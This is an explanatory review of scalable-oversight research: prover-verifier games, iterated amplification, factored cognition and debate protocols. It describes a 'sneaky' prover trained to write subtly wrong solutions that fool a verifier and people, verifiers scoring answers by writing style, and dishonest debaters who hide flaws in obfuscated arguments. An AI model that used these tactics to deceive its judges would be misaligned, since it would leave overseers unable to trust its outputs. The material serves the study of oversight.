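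Their explanation is that the two roles drifted into different writing styles. Nearly all helpful solutions are right and nearly all sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier that recognises the style can score well without checking any maths. To test this, the researchers trained a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. With the −2 reward, this model could tell the roles apart throughout training. With the reward in the table, its guesses were almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last.

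A round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The researchers add samples from both roles to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting weights and begin again. Only the collected solutions carry over, so in each new round the verifier trains on tricks that worked in earlier ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this game leads to legibility. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy, the other gives its best response, and neither could gain by changing. They show in Theorem 1 that, when the verifier commits first, a verifier and prover are at such an equilibrium exactly when they satisfy completeness and soundness.

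The idealised reward must always be higher for a solution that fits the prover's role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit the role, it must rise with the verifier's score. The argument is by contradiction. If the helpful prover gave a wrong solution at equilibrium, it could gain by switching to a correct one. If the verifier gave any credit to some wrong solution, the sneaky prover could gain by switching to that solution. And a verifier that rejected the helpful prover's correct solutions would be making avoidable errors.

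The last step assumes that some available verifier makes no errors. In the theorem, the prover can also be any fixed rule that assigns solutions to problems, but a language model can represent only some of these rules and produces its answers partly at random. Even if an equilibrium exists, training is not guaranteed to find it efficiently, so Kirchner and colleagues aim for an approximate, local one. The reward they found most useful also breaks the theorem's first condition (see the third row of the table). The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the game to push towards legibility, but does not guarantee that a trained prover will be legible.

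### Did people find the solutions easier to check?

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that training a model only for correct final answers made its solutions harder for people to judge. People made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

Checkability training avoided this decline. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's, and more of them were correct. The verifier's training included no human judgements of clarity, and Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check.

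The human study left out problems that the prover had solved in all or none of 128 attempts, which made up about a third of the problems in each round. This allowed a balanced comparison, but it removed the problems that the prover always failed, where people would most need to notice a mistake.

The verifier also became harder to fool. The helpful and sneaky provers shared one set of weights, so the sneaky prover might have struggled only because the same weights were also being trained to be helpful. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to attack a finished verifier, using three different rewards. From the second round onwards, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute (the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training) resisted all three attacks for as long as they ran. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable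 to two of them for several rounds. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are far from a complete test of soundness.

The flaws that still fooled the verifier became subtler. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, and Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. In the first round, a sneaky solution set the problem up correctly but gave five times nine as 36. In the third round, one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every calculation in the third-round solution is correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the mistake.

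People's accuracy on sneaky solutions also fell over the rounds in the potentially flawed pilot. Contractors judged the rounds in order, so fatigue could explain the fall. If the fall is real, the training that makes honest solutions easier to judge also produces a model whose dishonest solutions are harder for people to catch. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such a model to create examples for training critics.

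The researchers also tried the game without the helpful and sneaky roles, rewarding the prover only for a high verifier score and retraining the verifier on the results. This made the verifier somewhat more robust but did not significantly improve people's accuracy. The roles may therefore matter for human legibility, but the human data again come from the flawed pilot.

### How weak can the verifier be?

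Training behaved much the same when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father opened with several sentences about defining "useful concepts" and concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars. Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became good at maths but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

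Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the solutions. If it can't tell a correct calculation from nonsense, the prover can earn a high score with nonsense. If the verifier is as large as the prover, their abilities are similar, so a sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

They also concede that poorly chosen training settings might be responsible. This is a serious possibility, because they tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, then reused that mix for the other sizes. The human judgements for the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot, and the main human study tested only the training run that used the thousandth-compute verifier. The range from a thousandth to a sixtieth is therefore a finding about how training behaved, and we don't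 know whether people would find the resulting solutions equally legible across that range.

If the lower limit is real, a judge whose ability stays fixed while provers improve would eventually fall below it, and developers would then need a model of intermediate ability to help with oversight. The limit probably also depends on the task, since a verifier too small for grade-school arithmetic might manage an easier subject.

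### The legibility tax

Training a model to give checkable answers makes it less accurate than training it for correct answers alone. OpenAI reports that the model trained for checkability, called the helpful prover, achieved half the improvement. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness.

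Whether greater legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much better the judge becomes at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained only for correctness gets 80 of 100 problems right, and that a judge struggling with its solutions accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 64 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If a more legible model gets only 60 right, but the judge accepts 90 per cent of its right solutions and 10 per cent of its wrong ones, the judge accepts 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones. That is ten fewer right answers and four fewer wrong ones, which would be worse for homework but perhaps better where a mistake could cause serious harm.

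Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may exaggerate the legibility tax, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it to the verifier. A person solving a hard problem often fills a page with false starts before writing a clean solution, and would probably do worse if every line of the rough work had to persuade a reader. The researchers suggest training one model to solve problems and another to turn its work into a legible argument. They add that pressure on the reasoning itself might also teach a model to hide its intentions.

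### A separate model for the write-up

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee prove a theorem, similar to Kirchner and colleagues', that equilibrium guarantees completeness, soundness and a faithful translator. "Faithful" here means only that the translation ends with the solver's answer, and the translation may not describe how the solver reached it.

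Kim and Lee also define completeness more narrowly. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to be right on every problem, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct answers. A model that gets some problems wrong can therefore still count as perfectly checkable, provided that the verifier rejects its wrong answers.

The experiment used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator, and a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion for the verifier. Both were small and well behind the best models of 2026. On 1,024 grade-school maths problems held back for testing, their accuracy was:

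| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Training with the ordinary game left accuracy nearly 35 percentage points below the solver's, while the translator was almost as accurate as the solver. But the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so its accuracy would be almost the same however badly it wrote. The accuracy figures therefore confirm that it copied the answers reliably, and the claim that it avoids the legibility tax depends on whether its write-ups are easier to check.

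The evidence for that is weaker. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee also observed that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they did not test people.

A translator's job is harder when the solver is wrong, as this one was on 43 per cent of the problems. A good translation should then make the mistake easier to see, but the faithful role still requires the translator to argue for the solver's answer. Under the practical reward, a translation with an above-average verifier score gets a bonus if the solver was right and an equal penalty if it was wrong. This discourages the translator from making wrong answers highly convincing, but the translator's accuracy and faithfulness don't show whether a reader would catch those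 answers.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two tasks. In Kim and Lee's comparison run of the ordinary game, the prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could have been another main cause of its low accuracy. A fairer comparison would give that prover the same private working space as the solver and measure how much of the 35-point loss remained.

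### Beyond grade-school maths

Both sets of experiments used grade-school maths, where the solutions follow familiar patterns and a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Kirchner and colleagues want to extend the method to harder maths, to code and to tasks that depend on human preferences. They doubt it suits questions whose answers are hard to justify in words. For example, people recognise faces easily but struggle to explain how.

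In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) place the earlier games in a common framework, add several new ways for provers and verifiers to interact, and test them with language models on a code-validation task. They also argue that the single-message protocol used by both Anil et al. and Kirchner et al. has important theoretical limitations. Kirchner et al. expect that a verifier would learn from far fewer examples if it could ask questions over several rounds.

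For harder problems, there is more evidence about what ordinary training produces than about what training for checkability could achieve. Roytburg and colleagues scored solutions to maths, science and logic problems with two widely available reward models and a third model that rates individual steps. Among problems that all the strong models had solved, the scores barely correlated with how much the reasoning helped weaker models. Training on these scores would therefore do little to encourage reasoning that weaker models can use. Roytburg and colleagues propose also rewarding models for how much their reasoning helps weaker models, but have not tried it.

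For some code, developers can replace a learned judge with a program verifier, which checks whether code provably meets a formal specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training a model against such a verifier. The share of held-out tasks for which the model generated correct code rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent on one set of verification problems, DafnyBench, and from 56.3 to 100 per cent on another, SWE-Proof. The model also improved on three sets it had never trained on, one of which used an unfamiliar proof language. However, the reward included an integrity audit that could override the verifier, and somebody still has to judge whether the specification correctly describes what the code should do.

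A fixed checker can also protect users after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* contrasts prover-verifier games with Self-Proving Models, a 2025 proposal in which a hand-written verifier queries the model about each answer. That verifier must be sound against every possible prover, and the learned verifiers in checkability training lack this guarantee.

Checkability training also needs correct answers at two points. The verifier learns from solutions that developers have marked right or wrong, and the prover's reward depends on whether its solution matches the known answer. Neither signal exists for questions that nobody can answer reliably. Kirchner and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as checking whether a model's answers agree with one another, or training on subjects with known answers and hoping that legibility carries over to subjects without them. They expect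 that training on varied subjects could help, but they had only one dataset and could not test this.

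## How does amplification build hard answers out of easy ones?

Checkability training needs questions whose answers developers already know. Iterated amplification is meant for questions that nobody can answer directly, as long as a person can say which easier questions would help.

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and write Amplify^H(X) for H working with several copies of X. One pass through the loop has four steps:

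1. H reads a question Q and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H can then ask more subquestions in the light of that answer.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to Q.
4. X trains to give that combined answer when it sees Q alone.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions easy enough to manage without help, and X learns to copy those answers. X can then answer a wider range of questions after each pass, as in OpenAI's example of defending a computer network. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification because X imitates the combined answers.

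Suppose a table maps each number from 1 to 64 to a number in that range, and the question is where 16 steps through the table lead from 5. H asks X where 8 steps from 5 lead. If X answers 41, H asks where 8 steps from 41 lead and gives X's reply as the answer to the original question. X can answer 8-step questions because it learned from pairs of 4-step answers, which came from pairs of 2-step answers that H worked out by reading the table. X therefore gets a training answer for the 16-step question, although H never followed the table for more than two steps.

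This is why nobody has to label a hard question directly. H only decides how to split the question and combine the answers to its parts, and the procedure produces the label. Where a question involves values, H's way of combining the parts also defines what counts as a good answer. For example, somebody comparing two transit systems has to decide how much extra usefulness would justify a higher cost, and X is supposed to learn that judgement along with the facts.

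Training discards the tree of subquestions, and Christiano and colleagues expect the finished model to work out its answers in some other way. The user therefore gets no chain of small steps to check unless someone reruns the splitting procedure. H has to be able to follow the argument during training, but afterwards the user relies on the model having learned well.

### Five puzzles and a program in place of the person

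Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle, using a hand-written program as H. The program could split each puzzle, and it looked up single facts, such as one entry in a table, without error.

| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does following a table k times lead? | Follow half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
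| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first point on the path and ask how far is left | 24,000 |
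| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point nearer the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |

To call the program less often, the researchers trained a second model to predict its decisions and used this model to generate most of the training data. They started with small puzzles and made them larger whenever X correctly predicted at least 85 per cent of the combined answers.

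For comparison, they trained a model on correct answers to the full puzzles. Amplification never saw those answers, but it learned all five kinds of puzzle with at worst a modest slowdown. It took about twice as much computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of solved examples, far too many to buy from a human expert. Amplification needed only the thousands of calls in the table, because learning how to split a puzzle is much easier than learning how to solve it.

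The experiment shows that the loop can be stable even though X learns from a target that keeps changing. But Christiano and colleagues say that it does not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. The program's splits were always correct, and each puzzle had a known solution method. Even so, some accuracy was lost at each level. X was always less accurate than the combined answers it imitated, and the combined answers at one level were slightly less accurate than X was at the level below, because each combined answer needed several of X's answers to be right.

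### Summarising books that the judges had not read

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran the main early test with people in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels averaging over 100,000 words. A labeller took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. The researchers instead gave labellers smaller tasks, each of which took less than a fiftieth of that time.

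A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. This usually took three levels above the passages. When labellers wrote or compared summaries for training, they looked only at the text the model had been given for that step. Above the lowest level, this text was the model's own earlier summaries.

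The researchers then tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, which it had not seen in training. Two labellers read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, as did some human-written ones, and over 15 per cent scored 5. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's. Its whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than its work on any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level.

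One of their examples shows how a judge can miss such an error. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given too little of the chapter and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A judge at the next level would have understood a summary that repeated the mistake, but the labelling rules would have required the judge to count it as accurate.

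Other information can be lost before it reaches a judge. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds through many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The summaries also tended to list events instead of telling a coherent story.

Amplification's distinctive step, training on the higher-level questions, contributed little. A model trained only on the first group of passages in each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as one trained at every level. This is good evidence that the skill of summarising carries over to harder inputs, but it doesn't show that training at the higher levels helps. The last model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop or rule out a bug. They did find that labellers agreed less with one another when they worked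 from less coherent summaries, so errors lower in the tree also made the judges' verdicts less consistent.

### How small errors add up

Suppose somebody splits a question in two, splits each half in two, and continues for seven levels. This gives 128 small questions. If the model answers each correctly 99 per cent of the time, its errors are independent and the final answer needs every part to be right, the chance that the whole is right is

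0.99^128 ≈ 0.28.

This assumes that nobody makes a mistake when combining the answers. Somebody has to combine two answers at 127 points in the tree. If each of those steps is also 99 per cent reliable, the chance falls to about 8 per cent.

Asking for each small answer three times and taking the majority helps a great deal. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which happens with probability

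3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

With perfect combining, all 128 majorities are then right about 96 per cent of the time.

But this calculation assumes that the three copies make mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 28 per cent. Now suppose the model still errs on 1 per cent of questions, but only a tenth of those errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong. Voting then brings the chance that the whole answer is correct to about 85 per cent, and adding more votes cannot raise it above 88 per cent.

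Wrong subanswers matter less in some tasks. For example, a wrong detail about a minor character may never reach the final summary of a novel. The person combining the answers may also notice that two of them conflict. In the puzzle experiments, the program returned a question mark when subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, so that X did not learn from a guess.

### A million steps without a mistake

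*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far splitting and voting can go with language models. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The paper cites an earlier 2025 test in which reasoning models' success fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

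In their system, MAKER, a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, chooses each move. It sees only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system keeps sampling answers until one leads every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

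The chance of completing s moves without an error is this number raised to the power s. Without voting, a model that is wrong once in a thousand moves has practically no chance of getting through a million. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks remain practical. MAKER used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without an error.

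The formula also shows when voting does harm. If a model is right only 40 per cent of the time on some step and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy to 23 per cent. Voting favours the model's most likely answer, so it helps only where that answer is right.

The model's errors were largely independent at first. In two runs on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two answers were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such moves, but there were many more when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of these shared errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason, although it was the same kind of task as the others.

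The result is weaker evidence for amplification than the number of steps suggests. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. They also knew the right move at every point, so they could measure the model's error rate before choosing k. They describe this as a test of execution, and leave "insights", such as working out a strategy, mostly to future work. They report promising results from a preliminary experiment in which models also chose how to split the multiplication of large numbers. In the main experiment, agreement between copies of the model decided every move, so no person or model had to judge a difficult argument.

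### Can a judge assess one piece at a time?

Amplification assumes that hard questions can be split into parts a judge can assess. The research organisation Ought studied this as factored cognition, which means breaking thinking into pieces small enough to check or automate separately. In its *Factored Cognition* project, Ought built software for splitting questions repeatedly and ran a collaborative experiment with programming puzzles.

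Ought (2020) also tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. At least four judges rated each step without seeing the rest, and the argument passed only if every step did. In debate, the judge would instead follow a single disputed branch.

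Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full trees, the procedure accepted only 1 of 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of 24 true ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. However, the researchers chose the rule for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the results, and that rule came close to using the most sceptical judge's rating alone. Judges disagreed widely, and using their median rating gave an accuracy of only 55 per cent. Simpler trees with no subclaims reached 65 per cent, and Ought could not say whether adding subclaims had made a real difference.

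The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. Its supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The whole review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did, so the judge of that step never saw the evidence against the claim. The same problem occurred in the marriage proposal example, but with a model instead of people.

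In another argument, the subclaims established that a film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading despite a ban in China. Judges accepted the conclusion that the reviewer was glad the film's *political statement* was spreading, but the reviewer cared about its artistic treatment of history. Checking each subclaim more carefully would not have helped, because the error was in the inference from the subclaims to the conclusion. Ought concluded that many single steps were still too complex, and hoped that larger trees would fix this.

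### Parts that still need judgement

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that splitting a question into parts will remove the need for difficult judgements. The group includes Geoffrey Irving, who helped to propose debate. They consider a plan in which AI systems do much of the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe. One part of that decision might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model reveals about the real one. Experts may disagree even about this smaller question, and a wrong answer could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. They argue that existing protocols assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

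They also argue that a judge can assess every part correctly and still combine them badly. Suppose ten papers each report evidence that a new system is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. Each result is three times as likely if the system is honest as if it is scheming, and the judge starts from even odds. If the results are independent, the odds in favour of honesty become 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If they all rest on one shared assumption and would all be right or all be wrong, they are worth no more than one result, and the odds are only 3 to 1, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of scheming.

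Researchers could see two copies making the same mistake in the Towers of Hanoi because the researchers knew the right move. In the safety example, nobody knows the answer, and the papers may share assumptions that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI systems than with human researchers, because copies of a model share their weights and training data. If the systems picked out a few key papers, combining them would be easier, but the judge would have to trust the systems' choice.

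The best reply is that amplification never needed perfect splits. Christiano and colleagues require only that a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better, the next model can learn from that improvement. They point out that human organisations often far outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of a model would not have. Bowkis and colleagues agree that splitting is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say it is an open question how often this is true of the research they have in mind.

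This reply works better for improving a model than for deciding when to trust it. Each round can raise average accuracy without correcting mistakes that the copies share and the person doesn't notice. The next model then learns those mistakes as correct answers. Human organisations have some protection from this because their members have different training and tend to make different mistakes.

Researchers have proposed ways to add some of that protection. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording a question between votes and using more varied models. Wu and colleagues think judges should be able to consult the original book when a summary looks confused. That could have exposed the mistaken marriage proposal, if anyone had been suspicious of it. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new protocols on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and whose parts have errors that are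 correlated in complicated ways. Using different models would make shared errors less likely but would not correct the biases of the person who combines their answers.

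## Why might debate let a judge of easy claims settle a hard question?

Errors accumulate in amplification because somebody has to combine all the subanswers. In debate, an opponent picks out one subanswer as wrong, and the judge rules on that one alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's argument for this design, in their 2018 paper from OpenAI, has four premises:

1. A wrong answer needs at least one false claim to support it.
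2. The opponent can find a false claim and earns reward for exposing it.
3. Each challenge replaces the claim in dispute with a smaller one, and a debater who abandons a claim loses.
4. The judge can rule correctly on the small claim that is left.

If all four are true, a debater with a wrong answer will lose to a good opponent, while a debater with a right answer can defend every claim the opponent attacks.

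### Seven moves through 128 claims

Irving and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with a debate about how many primes lie below some very large number. In a smaller version, the question is how many of the numbers from 1 to 128 are prime. The answer depends on 128 small claims, one about each number. The right answer is 31, but Alice says 32. At each move, Alice splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob picks the half with the wrong count.

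| Move | Alice's counts | Bob disputes | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64: 18; 65–128: 14 | 65–128 | 13 |
| 2 | 65–96: 7; 97–128: 7 | 65–96 | 6 |
| 3 | 65–80: 4; 81–96: 3 | 81–96 | 2 |
| 4 | 81–88: 1; 89–96: 2 | 89–96 | 1 |
| 5 | 89–92: 2; 93–96: 0 | 89–92 | 1 |
| 6 | 89–90: 1; 91–92: 1 | 91–92 | 0 |
| 7 | 91: 1; 92: 0 | 91 | 0 |

At each move the judge checks that Alice's two counts add up to the disputed total. At the end, the judge sees that 91 is 7 × 13 and rules against Alice. Doubling the range adds only one move, so twenty moves would be enough for more than a million numbers.

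If the judge is right about 99 per cent of small claims and makes no mistakes in addition, its verdict here will be right 99 per cent of the time. An amplification tree that needed 128 equally reliable parts to be right would succeed only about 28 per cent of the time. But debate moves most of the work from the judge to Bob, who has to choose the correct half seven times in a row. If he chose at random, the debate would reach 91 only once in 128 attempts.

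The judge may not need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater names the first mistake, and the debate narrows to whether one statement about "functors" follows from three others that both debaters accept. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the statement follows. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, since a debater might hide a flaw in a statement that only looks logical.

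### What the PSPACE theorem says

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a measure of how far debate could extend a judge's reach. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program, H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If Alice makes a statement x about question q and Bob replies with y, Alice has a winning strategy when

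there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, there is something Alice can say that will convince the judge for every reply Bob could make. Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every", and lets the same judge settle harder problems. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time. They include finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. A judge who could only check a single model's answer directly would be limited to the class NP, whose problems have solutions that are easy to check once found.

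A well-known theorem about interactive proofs shows that a single model can also convince a judge of any answer in PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why a second debater is still needed in general. The theorem relies on an exact mathematical description of what the judge is checking. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, which researchers can only consult one question at a time, and in that setting the theorem is false. Competition between two models restores much of the judge's lost ability to check answers. One model may be enough in special cases. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) says that the single-model protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) work if the final answer would survive errors in a small share of the human judgements, or if those judgements follow a simple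 algebraic pattern.

The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so they find any flaw that exists. It also assumes that the judge makes no errors on the final claim. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They also worry that training might never settle on perfect play. For example, two debaters might both learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither tells any. One could then start lying again and win.

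Their one experiment supports the rule that a debater must stick to a claim. The judge was a small neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent if the liar had to name a false digit in advance. Accuracy rose to only 74.4 per cent if the liar could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel's value, and both could see the whole image, so the experiment doesn't show that an honest debater can find a flaw in a complicated argument.

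### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of the protocol with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems by changing the rules, but they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They thought this might limit both debate and amplification.

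Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. If Bob can't tell which, a random challenge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the false step, even if he is certain that the conclusion is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives another example involving prime numbers, which it credits to Barnes. Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains it. One of these claims must be false. To find it, Bob would have to work out which range contains the factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Alice doesn't know which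 claim is false either, but she can still make the argument.

The judge has no good rule for such a debate. If Alice wins unless Bob locates the flaw, she wins 999 times out of 1,000 and training rewards her for lying, so the rule sacrifices soundness. Letting Bob win by insisting that there must be a flaw somewhere sacrifices completeness, because he could then defeat every correct long argument.

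In this example, Bob could show the judge the fast test instead of attacking Alice's ranges, if the rules allowed it. That works only when the honest debater has a short argument of its own. A model that has learned to recognise bad research plans from thousands of examples might predict with high confidence that a plan will fail but have no such argument.

Obfuscated arguments don't contradict the PSPACE theorem, because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor the number. But they show how much the theorem depends on that assumption. Researchers have since tried to design protocols that work without it.

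### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In this protocol, Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads all of it and names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. To defend the claim about the large number, Alice would have to write a separate line for every possible factor, and there are far too many. If the number were small enough for her to write them all, Bob could work through the lines and find the false one.

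The name refers to the modest effort the protocol requires of both the honest debater and the judge. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

People often disagree about a step, so the full protocol has Alice state a probability. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

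Random steps give a dishonest debater another way to cheat, as Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018. In a simulation with thousands of random events, Alice could choose outcomes that were each plausible but together extremely improbable. Doubly-efficient debate prevents this by having both debaters contribute to each random number, so that neither can control it.

The protocol with uncertain judgements also requires that if the probabilities of the human judgements all shift by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of judgements needed grows with the square of K, so the method saves effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. Even when K is 1 and the number of judgements doesn't grow with the number of steps, the formula in the paper gives about 20 million samples of human judgement on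 the disputed step. The researchers chose the formula's constants to make a proof work, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

The greater difficulty is that somebody has to write the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be short when written for an AI system, but too long for any system to produce when every step has to be simple enough for a person. For example, a model that wrote a computer program would have to document every part fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate was supposed to avoid this work by splitting a claim only where the opponent challenges it.

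### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, returns to splitting claims but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. A round has three steps:

1. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

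The next round splits the subclaim that Alice picked, and the judge rules on the last subclaim. If v is the judge's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) and p is Bob's probability, Alice's reward in the final round is v − p if she said "too low" and p − v if she said "too high". Bob's reward is the negative of hers.

We can apply this rule to the argument with one false step in 1,000. Bob doesn't know which step is false, so Bob gives each a probability of 0.999. Alice doesn't know either, and picks a step at random and says "too low". Alice's average reward is

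0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

A hidden flaw therefore earns Alice nothing. To profit, Alice would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is.

A dishonest Bob could defeat a true claim by giving it a low probability. In every round before the last, Alice therefore also earns reward for spotting a mismatch between the probability Bob gives a claim and the probabilities he then gives its parts. Bob must eventually change position or face the judge. The rewards increase each round, so an honest Alice's gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

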